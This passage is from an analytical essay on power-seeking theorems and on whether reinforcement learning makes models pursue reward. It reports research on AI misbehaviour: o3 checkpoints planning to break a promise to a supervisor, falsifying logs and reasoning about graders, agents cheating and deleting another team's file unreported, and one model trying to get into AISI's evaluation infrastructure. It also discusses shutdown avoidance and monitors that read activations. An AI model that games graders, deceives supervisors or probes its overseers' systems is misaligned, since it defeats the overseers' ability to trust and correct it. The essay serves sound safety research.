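Alternatively, one could say that a sophisticated agent would recognise all the Dreamland states as much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this view, but he thinks it gives up the style of argument that produced the theorem. If a large network of states is no more attractive than a single shutdown state, we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

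The best defense of the theorem is probably to take this second course and change what is counted, since agents may care about features of outcomes and not about the labels of states. Suppose an agent cares only about how many widgets it makes. Every Dreamland state yields none, and the three other end states yield one, two and three. If we assign four different values to the four widget totals, Dreamland is again optimal in a quarter of the arrangements, whether shutdown is one state or is split into 97.

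But someone now has to specify which features the agent cares about, and the structure of the environment does not determine them. If the agent cares only about whether it obeyed an order to switch off, there are only two values to assign, and shutdown is optimal under one of the two ways of assigning them.

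## Whether a trained network pursues the reward it was trained on

The theorem concerns reward functions that an agent actually maximises, so applying it to the training reward assumes that the trained network pursues that reward. Turner, the theorem's first author, came to think that this assumption is usually false.

### Reward as a change of weights

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. He argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents, because reward only determines how the weights change, and it can do that whether or not the network represents reward.

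Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Every press makes the robot more likely to collect trash in similar situations. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself. But that would only make it press the button more often in future, and its training has given it no reason to do that. Turner also asks why a network early in training should learn to pursue reward in particular. If the training room has blue walls, blue walls accompany the binned trash just as reliably as reward does.

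A very small network makes the argument easier to check. Its only choice is whether to act on the object in front of it, which means binning the object if it is trash and pressing it if it is a button. The probability of acting is σ(aT + bP), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). T is 1 if the object looks like trash, and P is 1 if the network predicts that acting will bring reward. Otherwise they are 0. The weights a and b start at 0, so at first the robot acts half the time. Binning trash earns 1 and ignoring it earns 0. After the robot acts, a policy-gradient method changes a by

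step size × (reward − average reward) × (1 − probability of acting) × T

and changes b by the same formula with P in place of T. A weight whose input is 0 therefore doesn't move. Here is the robot's behaviour once it bins 99% of the trash it meets in training.

| Network predicts reward during training | Bins trash in training | Presses the button later |
|---|---|---|
| No | 99% | 50% |
| Yes, from the start | 99% | 91% |

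In the first case b stays at 0, and the robot is no more likely to press the button than it was before training. In the second case the two weights rise together to about 2.3 each. The robot then usually presses the button, but it is just as likely to bin trash when it expects no reward for doing so. Training cannot favour one aim over the other because trash and reward always occurred together.

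In an intermediate case, the network learns to predict reward only after it already bins 99% of the trash. The weight b then starts to grow, but about 25 times more slowly than it would have at the beginning, because little reward is left to gain. Turner similarly wrote in the comments on his essay that simpler features a network learns early can leave later ones with hardly any gradient.

The first version of the essay described reward as strengthening the computations that led to it. Turner corrected this in November 2022 because it is not true of policy-gradient methods in general. In the small network, for example, an episode in which the robot ignores the trash also raises a, because its reward was below average. His revised claim is that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In 2023 he added that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient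 methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the environment.

Turner responded to the objection that training should select networks that pursue high scores because it selects networks that score highly. He argued that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always goes with reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known case in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead.

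Turner also thought that a robot that cared about cleaning up trash would have a reason to *avoid* the button, because pressing it would change what the robot cares about and the trash would stay on the floor. This is an argument from instrumental convergence, since it assumes that agents with most goals will protect those goals. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that the robot would probably still want control of the button, so that nobody else could change its values. Pope called this power-seeking, as distinct from reward-seeking. So even if Turner is right that networks don't pursue reward, they could still seek power for other reasons.

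### Turner's corrections to his own work

The 2021 paper on optimal policies described reward functions as if they were an agent's goals. Turner later wrote that it makes the "reward is the optimization target" mistake "super strongly", and that its 2022 sequel does so less. He added disclaimers to the 2021 paper and called the revised version "at least passable" in this respect. In the sequel's first footnote, Turner and Tadepalli similarly admit to using the term "reward function" "somewhat loosely" for a trained agent's goals.

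He was harsher about the forum post that had introduced his early results, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. In a note added in May 2023, he called it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". In 2024 he withdrew his endorsement of another post, which had explained the argument about orbits. He still considered its technical explanations correct but thought its speculation was wrong, citing as an example its suggestion that deceptive alignment (behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later) is common in AI systems.

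Turner made his fullest concession in a forum exchange with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo had told him that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. For example, the optimal policy for human reproduction would probably have people born knowing arbitrarily large amounts of information, which doesn't help predict what people do. Ngo also objected that instrumental convergence is about the goals a system pursues after training, which may look nothing like the space of reward functions. Perhaps gradient descent easily produces agents that follow rules but hardly ever ones that plan for outcomes. In that case, networks trained on almost any reward would do well without acquiring convergent instrumental goals.

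At the time, Turner defended optimal policies as a simplified model that could be refined later. He has since added a note saying that Ngo was "very right", and that failing to listen was a serious error that made Turner's own work much less impactful.

None of these notes withdraws a proof. In the note to Ngo, Turner wrote that the theorems do have interesting implications, but for internal utility functions, which rank outcomes as represented in the agent's own planning. On this reading, the "reward function" in the theorem stands for a learned goal, and the training reward matters only through its effect on that goal. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that a very capable trained agent may optimise goals that it represents internally, and that different training rewards would instil different goals.

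Even if Turner's argument is right, the theorem can therefore still apply, but only to networks with goals of this kind. The reward itself would be one such goal, and several of Turner's critics think he too quickly dismissed the possibility that networks pursue it.

### Why a network might aim at reward after all

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under the essay that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world would tend to earn more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so he expected gradient descent to favour the first approach over time. This requires the most rewarded action to differ from the one that best completes the task at some point in training, as it usually does. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the same discussion that an AI trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by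 working out what the person will rate most highly.

The small network behaves as Christiano expected if we change its training slightly. Suppose the trainer wants one in ten trash-like objects left alone, acting on one of these earns −1, and the network can distinguish them from the rest. At first both weights rise. But once the robot bins nearly everything for which it predicts a reward, those successes barely change the weights, while every mistake still lowers *a*. Eventually *a* falls below zero, and the robot acts only when it predicts a reward.

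Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, answered that a small advantage in reward might not be decisive. For example, regularization, which penalises some weight settings, could favour a policy that earns slightly less. He also thought an agent that already cared about the task might deliberately avoid the experiences that would teach it to care about reward. Whether the agent has those experiences during training depends partly on how it explores.

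Some systems are built to pursue reward. They learn a model that predicts future rewards and search for the action with the highest predicted total. Jacob Cannell, another commenter, bet that EfficientZero, a system of this type, would go straight for the higher reward in a case where Turner imagined an agent holding back. Turner accepts that hard-coded planners, including AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, are exceptions to his argument, but he does not expect anyone to reach human-level general AI that way. Even such a planner maximises the reward its model predicts, and that prediction may be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

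A different reply, *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, agrees that a trained policy does not necessarily maximise reward. But it argues that researchers add a further round of selection on top of gradient descent, because they choose algorithms largely by how much reward the resulting policies earn. The post predicts that an agent trained with Dreamer, a general-purpose reinforcement learning method, would behave more like a reward maximiser when looking for cheese in a maze than an agent trained with an algorithm that researchers had picked because it was good enough to study. Turner agreed that this selection was worth pointing out but thought it was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward.

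Turner's argument is harder to apply to language models. He writes that starting reinforcement learning from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in a way he had not yet tried to analyse. Developers now train their best systems this way. A model trained on a large part of the internet has information about graders, benchmarks and hidden tests before it receives its first reward, so it starts much closer to the second row of the table than to the first. The forum post *Demand characteristics* accepts Turner's account of what reward does to weights and compares the model to a volunteer in a psychology experiment who can't help guessing what the researchers are looking for.

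Developers also train these models on many different tasks. Solving a maze and writing a sonnet take different skills, but both are scored, so a habit of working out the scoring could help with both. Turner acknowledged this possibility but added that the same training rewards the skills specific to each task just as much. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives the possibility more weight, arguing that training reinforces a widely applicable pattern of thought in more situations than a narrow one.

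### What happened during the training of o3

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is the best-documented case. Researchers have studied checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points) from a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, March 2026) defines "metagaming" as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story the model has been given. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over this stage of training, although the training included no alignment environments. Metagaming overall also became more common on both alignment and capability tests. In a test that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming rose steadily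 while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

A model's writing about graders is only indirect evidence of what it pursues, though. In another of these tests, a survey about the model's own wish for power, the model reasoned increasingly about what would be rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* comes closer to measuring behaviour. In its test, hints about reward compete with direct instructions, and the model followed the hints more often as capabilities training went on.

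Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran a causal test by changing what the model believed about its grader. They generated thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, and trained two copies of each checkpoint on them. One copy learned that OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. They used documents instead of putting these claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what leadership demands, so the model could not copy an account of how AI systems behave.

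Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could finish the task only by using that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, which used falsified reports instead of a broken promise, showed the same pattern. In one run, the late checkpoint generated reasoning that the leadership treated broken commitments as a serious failure and that the checkpoint's responses were usually graded on whether the tests pass. It then generated a plan to make the promise and break it.

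A model that had become more obedient to everyone might also react more strongly to such documents. Højmark and colleagues checked for this using Python style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law against one another in every pairing, at four checkpoints and on 14 coding tests. On average, the model moved towards the grader's side in all three pairings that included the grader. The other pairings changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

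Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four tests the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version, and the original model already leaned towards the grader. On two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests, the shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one and from 2 to 15 for the other.

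This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model give more weight to satisfying its grader, and it counts against Turner's expectation that reward would be at most a minor motive. The late checkpoint nearly meets his definition of a reward optimizer, because it often chose what it thought the grader would reward over what it thought its developers wanted. The evidence is weaker on whether approval is the model's final aim, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it satisfies the grader only to protect some other goal. They also treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the setting, and they measured it mainly in coding tasks.

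Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor reading the internal activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, in cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was helping that model earn reward.

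The o3 model that OpenAI released differs from the checkpoints. On the log-falsification test, metagaming was down from 54.9% in the checkpoints to 2.7% in the released version, and misaligned actions were down from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the log-falsification results improved because the model had better motives or because it had stopped writing down its thoughts about metagaming.

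### Approval and shutdown

If a model pursues its grader's approval, its goal is known, and we can learn little about that goal from a theorem about most goals. The optimal behavior then depends mainly on how far ahead the model looks. An agent that wanted as much approval as possible over an unlimited future would usually have a reason to avoid being shut down. It might also try to take over the grading, which Højmark and colleagues mention as the limiting case of reward-seeking.

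An agent's goal may be limited to approval for its current task. In one transcript OpenAI published, a late o3 checkpoint's reasoning about how to maximise its final reward includes the line "we only care about grade for this conversation". An agent with that goal loses nothing if someone switches it off after the conversation.

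## Whether more capable systems come closer to optimal policies

Turner and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning research tries to bring learned policies closer to the optimum, so results about optimal policies may describe where training is heading. They did not claim that trained policies are optimal. Their argument assumes that training algorithms approach an optimum, and that a policy which earns nearly the maximum reward behaves much like an optimal one. It also assumes that developers are trying only to maximise reward, which is often untrue in language-model training.

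### What the convergence proofs cover

In his exchange with Ngo, Turner pointed out that people often train agents with algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy in the end. The classic example is Q-learning. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action, which estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When the agent moves from s to s′, the program replaces the entry with

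Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward for s, α is the step size, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-learning*, proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1. The agent has to try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes have to shrink at a suitable rate, neither too fast nor too slowly.

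Policy-gradient methods have a similar guarantee. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that such a method reaches the optimum if every action in every state has its own weight, the gradient is exact, and training can start from any state. But in the worst case, according to Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, the number of updates needed grows faster than exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). The broadest result about shutdown concerns agents that care only about the long run, for which γ approaches 1 and this guarantee is weakest.

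Neither proof covers a large neural network. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so a language model can't visit each one or have a table entry for it. It has to share weights between situations, which can break the guarantee. In 1995 Leemon Baird constructed a tiny problem in which Q-learning with shared weights produces estimates that grow without limit. Turner acknowledged that nobody uses the tabular algorithms for serious work. Ngo added that engineers will always choose an algorithm that works over one with a proof. He also thought that an optimal table was the wrong model of intelligence, because looking up the right action takes no skill.

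Turner had a better argument, which needs no convergence proof. Given a goal, people can usually think of something that serves it better than being switched off, so a more intelligent system presumably can too. Turner compared this to playing chess against Garry Kasparov. He could not predict Kasparov's opening, but he could be confident that Kasparov would not let him win in two moves. The argument does not extend to everything an optimal agent would do. If some convoluted series of actions would give an agent godlike powers, nearly every optimal agent would carry it out, but we can't infer that real agents would, because they may never find it.

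This argument supports only the theorem's predictions that depend on easily found options. An appendix by Turner and colleagues contains a case where limited ability reverses the prediction. An agent can go left, where it can easily reach either of two end states, or right, where it can easily reach one. The right also has two more end states, but reaching each requires one particular action from an astronomically long list. For uniform rewards, an optimal agent has a POWER of 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. For an agent that can't find the two rare actions, the right is worth only 1/2, so going left gives it more power. If this agent improves enough to find both actions, its power-seeking action changes from left to right.

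### Nearly optimal reward, different behaviour

Suppose an agent can earn at most 99.5 without a certain power-seeking act and 100 with it. A policy that performs the act with probability p can then earn at most 99.5 + 0.5p. Since a policy that never performs the act can still earn 99.5% of the maximum, we can infer nothing about p from knowing only that a system earns at least 99%. If it earns at least 99.9%, p must be at least 0.8. The score constrains p only when the shortfall from the maximum is smaller than the gain from the act.

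The theorem does not give the size of that gain, because it only counts the reward functions for which one option is better, whether by a thousandth or by ten.

Avoiding shutdown often brings a large gain. In the robot's four-state building, going to the Workshop is worth 8.28 and pressing the switch is worth 4.5, so a robot that earns 95% of the maximum from the Hall must avoid the switch at least 89% of the time. The gain is also large on average for an agent choosing between shutdown and three other end states with independent uniform rewards. Avoiding shutdown is better three times out of four, by an average of 0.4, while shutdown is better the rest of the time, by an average of only 0.2. An agent that always avoids shutdown earns 94% of the optimal average, while one that always shuts down earns 62.5%.

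For an agent that already has many options, the gain from acquiring more can be tiny, depending on how the rewards are distributed. The table gives the average reward of the best option when rewards are drawn independently from either a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 or an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and no upper limit.

| Number of options | Best option, uniform rewards | Best option, exponential rewards |
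|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.83 |
| 199 | 0.995 | 5.87 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 7.48 |

With uniform rewards, an agent that settles for 199 options gives up only 0.4% of the reward it could get with 999. With exponential rewards, it gives up 22%. A nearly optimal agent may therefore have little reason to accumulate power if many outcomes are about as good as the best one, but a strong reason if a few rare outcomes are far better than the rest. The first case seems more realistic for a goal with a definite maximum score, such as passing a set of software tests.

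### The penalty for leaving the reference model

In much language-model training, developers do not ask for the highest possible reward. They start from a reference model, usually the network as it was before reinforcement learning, and maximise

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the new policy and the reference model assign to y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the new policy's responses. It is large if the new policy often gives responses that the reference model rarely gives. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

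This objective has an exact optimum:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can rewrite the objective as β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference model gives a certain power-seeking response one time in a million, and this response earns 1 more reward than the others, which all earn the same.

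| β | exp(1/β) | Probability of the response at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.0724 | about 1 million | 50% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Giving the response every time incurs a penalty of β × log(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 1.38, which is more than the reward gained from the response. At β = 0.05 it is 0.69, which is less. Halving β thus turns a rare behaviour into a nearly universal one. Doubling every reward has the same effect, so the value of β means little without knowing the scale of the rewards.

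A small advantage has much less effect. If the power-seeking response raises the reward from 0.995 to 1, then at β = 0.05 its probability rises from 1 in a million to only 1.1 in a million. It reaches 50% only when β falls to about 0.00036.

Developers have weakened this penalty as they moved from training on human preferences to training on answers that a program can check. A reward model fitted to human preferences is reliable only for responses like those people compared, which is a good reason to keep the trained model near the reference model. A program that checks a mathematical answer does not have this limitation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists automatic checks as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with a β of only 0.001, and the developers of DAPO, an open training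 method, dropped the penalty in 2025, arguing that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point anyway.

With a β of 0.001 and a reward of 0 or 1, the optimum hardly depends on the reference model, provided that the model gives a successful response at least occasionally. In theory, such training is therefore close to the plain maximisation that the theorem assumes. But training stops after a limited number of updates, and the usual algorithms restrict how far each update can move the policy, so the network may end up far from the optimum. The leading companies seldom publish these settings for their best models. If the reward depends only on the final answer, it favours acquiring power only where power helps to produce that answer.

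### Experiments on reward and power-seeking

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, the first large test of whether training for reward makes agents seek power. It contains 134 text adventure games with more than half a million scenes, which a language model labelled for power, harm and unethical behaviour. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to earn the games' achievements gained more power and behaved less ethically than an agent that chose actions at random. Fairly simple measures, such as an instruction to behave morally, reduced the harm but also lowered the reward agents earned.

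However, human authors wrote both the options and the achievements. In a story about court intrigue, the author may reward scheming because it makes a good plot, and an agent trained on that story learns the conventions of the genre. The reward-trained agent was also a small network by today's standards, while the language models in the comparison were prompted to play and not trained on the games' rewards. MACHIAVELLI is evidence that training can increase power-seeking when the reward favours it, but it does not test whether most rewards favour it.

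He, Li and colleagues (2025) compared language models more directly in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. They wrote 76 tasks that give a model a chance to pursue instrumental goals, such as evading shutdown or copying itself, and used another language model to judge the answers. Models trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems pursued such goals in about 43% of cases, compared with about 21% for models trained mainly on human preferences.

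The difference is large, but besides type of training, the two groups also differed in developer, size and training text, and the reasoning models had usually had preference training as well. The tasks mostly measured what a model wrote about a described situation, and a model that reasons at length has more chances to write down a suspicious plan. A better experiment would take one model and vary only the amount or type of reinforcement learning.

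The study of o3's checkpoints comes closer to this. Højmark and colleagues expected reward-seeking to increase with training because paying attention to the grader helps earn reward "under almost any reward function". That is an instrumental-convergence argument applied to the training process, and the results supported it. But they measured how much the model cared about approval, not its interest in acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown.

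Reinforcement learning can also make a model's behaviour more aligned. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The model improved on dozens of benchmarks of aligned behaviour, including in areas outside the training, and the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure. By contrast, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models rewarded for performance in four controlled environments learned to exploit loopholes in the reward, which ordinary performance monitoring could easily miss. In both studies, more optimisation made the models better at what their developers rewarded, even when that included cheating.

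### Cheating rates and capability

If more capable systems generally came closer to optimal policies, and those policies used forbidden shortcuts, cheating should increase with capability. Cheating is an imperfect stand-in for power-seeking, since an agent that copies an answer gains no lasting control. But some forms of cheating, such as gaining access to systems outside the task, are close to the power-seeking people worry about.

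Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

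The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that a developer's methods matter a great deal. Capability alone does not determine how often a model cheats. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of capability, because the companies with the strongest models may also work hardest to prevent cheating. A low rate can also mean that a model recognised it was being tested.

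The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much narrower range in cybersecurity tests that require models to find a hidden string by hacking a simulated system within set rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists cheating rates for five models, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Three successive OpenAI models had rates of 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6%. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend with capability and attributes much of the variation to training techniques. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

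In one case that went well beyond copying an answer, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation infrastructure. The attempt failed. The model was responding to a task that AISI had misconfigured so that nobody could solve it. The permitted actions therefore earned nothing, and any forbidden action that worked would have had a large advantage.

Behaviour can change a great deal even when capability does not. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% of agents cheated again if they had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

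Capability is still relevant to the danger. The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Later claims concern how likely misalignment is and whether the company could limit the harm. The company also concedes that its models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this part of the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it adds no new measurement of the models.

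Capability can matter even if it does not determine how often models cheat, because more capable models may, as AISI points out, cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage. The rate might also change. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Such a change is possible under the penalised objective, where halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the probability of the rare response from about 2% to over 99%.

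## What exploration and credit assignment let training find

The formula for the penalised optimum covers every possible response, even a one-in-a-million one. A training run covers far fewer because it changes the weights only in response to what the network did. An optimal policy, by contrast, takes the best course of action by definition, however hard it is to discover.

### Why an untried strategy drops out of the update

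In a policy-gradient method, the network works through N episodes, each a single attempt at a task. The training program then estimates the gradient of the expected return as

(1/N) Σᵢ (Gᵢ − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Gᵢ is the total reward in episode i, and b is an average return. The inner sum runs over the actions the network took in that episode, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the weights that most quickly makes action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. This is the rule that trained the robot in the Hall, written for whole episodes.

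A course of action that appears in none of the N episodes has no term in this sum. Its probability can still change, because probabilities must add up to 1 and the network shares weights between situations, but the change does not depend on the reward it would have produced.

Suppose an agent could take control of a computer system in five particular steps, and is rewarded only for completing all five. If it takes each step with probability 0.01, the whole sequence appears with probability 0.01⁵, or once in ten billion episodes. A run of a million episodes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. One success would still leave the sequence rare. If a separate weight controls each step and the learning rate is 0.1, a reward of 1 raises the probability of each step from 1% to about 1.1%, and the full sequence then appears about once in six billion episodes.

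Better estimates of the gradient do not remove the problem. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal and colleagues prove convergence assuming that training can start from any state, and give an example of what can happen without this assumption. The agent has to walk along a chain of states where only one of four actions leads onwards and the only reward is at the far end. If the agent picks the right action less than a quarter of the time, even the exact gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. For 600 steps it is below 10⁻⁷¹, although the policy earns almost nothing.

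Other algorithms solve the same chain in a manageable number of attempts, so the difficulty comes from the method, not the environment. *PC-PG* (2020) lists several techniques that help policy-gradient methods explore, such as bonuses for rarely visited states, which help in games with sparse rewards like Montezuma's Revenge. These bonuses can themselves make survival useful. Turner and colleagues point out that avoiding death in Atari games helps an agent rewarded for curiosity as well as one trying to finish the game.

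### POWER for an agent with limited knowledge

Appendix C of the 2021 paper starts from a similar worry. Some policy has you choose the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore replace the optimal policy with a function called pol, which takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the best policy the agent knows about. POWER relative to pol is

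E[(1 − γ) V(s′)]

where s′ is the state after the agent's next action and V is the value the agent actually achieves from there by following pol. The average runs over reward functions and over anything random in the agent's choices or the environment. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

The appendix applies this to the earlier environment with two end states on the left and three on the right. Reaching either of two end states on the right requires one particular action out of 10 to the power 10¹⁰. An agent that experiments at random soon learns to reach the other three end states, but it will almost certainly never reach these two.

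| What the agent knows | POWER at the start, uniform rewards | Move that seeks more power |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | neither |
| How to reach three end states | 3/4 | left |
| How to reach all five | 5/6 | right |

An agent that acts at random does the same thing whatever the rewards are, so it gets the average of a single draw. Later it gets the best of three draws, and finally the best of five. The theorem on optimal policies applies only to the last row.

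The appendix does not explain where pol comes from. The agent in the appendix learns a map of the environment, which it can then use for any goal. A network trained by policy gradients on one reward function may learn an excellent policy for that function and hardly any for the others. The theorem's proof swaps the rewards of two states and assumes that the agent does equally well after the swap, but such a network may not do equally well.

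### Benefits that arrive late

Even if the network tries a useful action, training has to connect that action with a reward that may come much later. This is the credit assignment problem. In the formula above, the same return Gᵢ multiplies the term for every action in the episode, whether or not that action affected the return.

Suppose a robot can pick up a spare battery at the start of an episode, which adds 1 to its reward a hundred steps later. Meanwhile, a hundred unrelated chance events each add or subtract about 1, so returns have a standard deviation of 10. If the robot picks up the battery half the time, it takes about 1,600 episodes for the difference in average return between episodes with and without the battery to reach twice its standard error. If the benefit came immediately, with only one chance event to obscure it, 16 episodes would be enough. If the benefit is delayed and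 the robot picks up the battery in only 1% of episodes, it takes about 40,000.

Developers can reduce this noise by training a second network to predict the return and comparing the actual return with the prediction. But that network also has to learn from experience how much a spare battery adds to the return.

Discounting directly shrinks the value of late benefits. A benefit of 10 that arrives after a hundred steps is worth 3.7 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.0003 at γ = 0.9. If collecting the battery reduces reward by 1, training at γ = 0.9 therefore discourages the robot from collecting it.

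The penalised objective for language models has no discount, so the end of the episode matters more. Suppose an agent fixing a bug could copy a password that would be useful next week. Gᵢ doesn't include that benefit because it comes after the episode ends. If copying the password takes time away from the bug, the update makes copying less likely. Similarly, if developers switch an agent off only between episodes, it loses no reward by being off, and training gives it no direct practice in resisting shutdown.

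This is a serious objection to applying the broadest shutdown theorem, which concerns an agent with an unlimited future, but a weaker reason to expect that trained systems won't seek power. An agent does earn reward when it uses a password to fix today's bug, and a habit of collecting passwords may continue after training in settings where nothing marks the end of an episode. With longer training tasks, more of the delayed benefits also arrive before the episode ends. If people sometimes interrupt the agent halfway through a task during training, it loses reward each time and can learn to avoid interruptions.

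### How pretraining changes the odds

The one-in-ten-billion figure assumes a network with little prior knowledge of which actions to take. A language model has already learned from human text, which includes many accounts of fraud, hacking and office politics, and each step it takes in a plan makes the next one more likely. This can make the model vastly more likely to carry out all five steps of a plan than the figure implies.

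| Probability of each step | Average number of episodes per success |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10 billion |
| 10% | 100,000 |
| 30% | about 410 |
| 50% | 32 |

At 30% per step, an ordinary training run would find the plan many times. The exploration objection is therefore much weaker for a language model than for a network that starts from random weights, at least for plans that people have written about. For other plans, the objection's strength depends on whether reinforcement learning can give a model abilities it did not get from pretraining. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2025.

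### The dispute over the limits of the base model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They reasoned that if training taught new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead even when both models get many attempts.

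The trained models solved more problems than the base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

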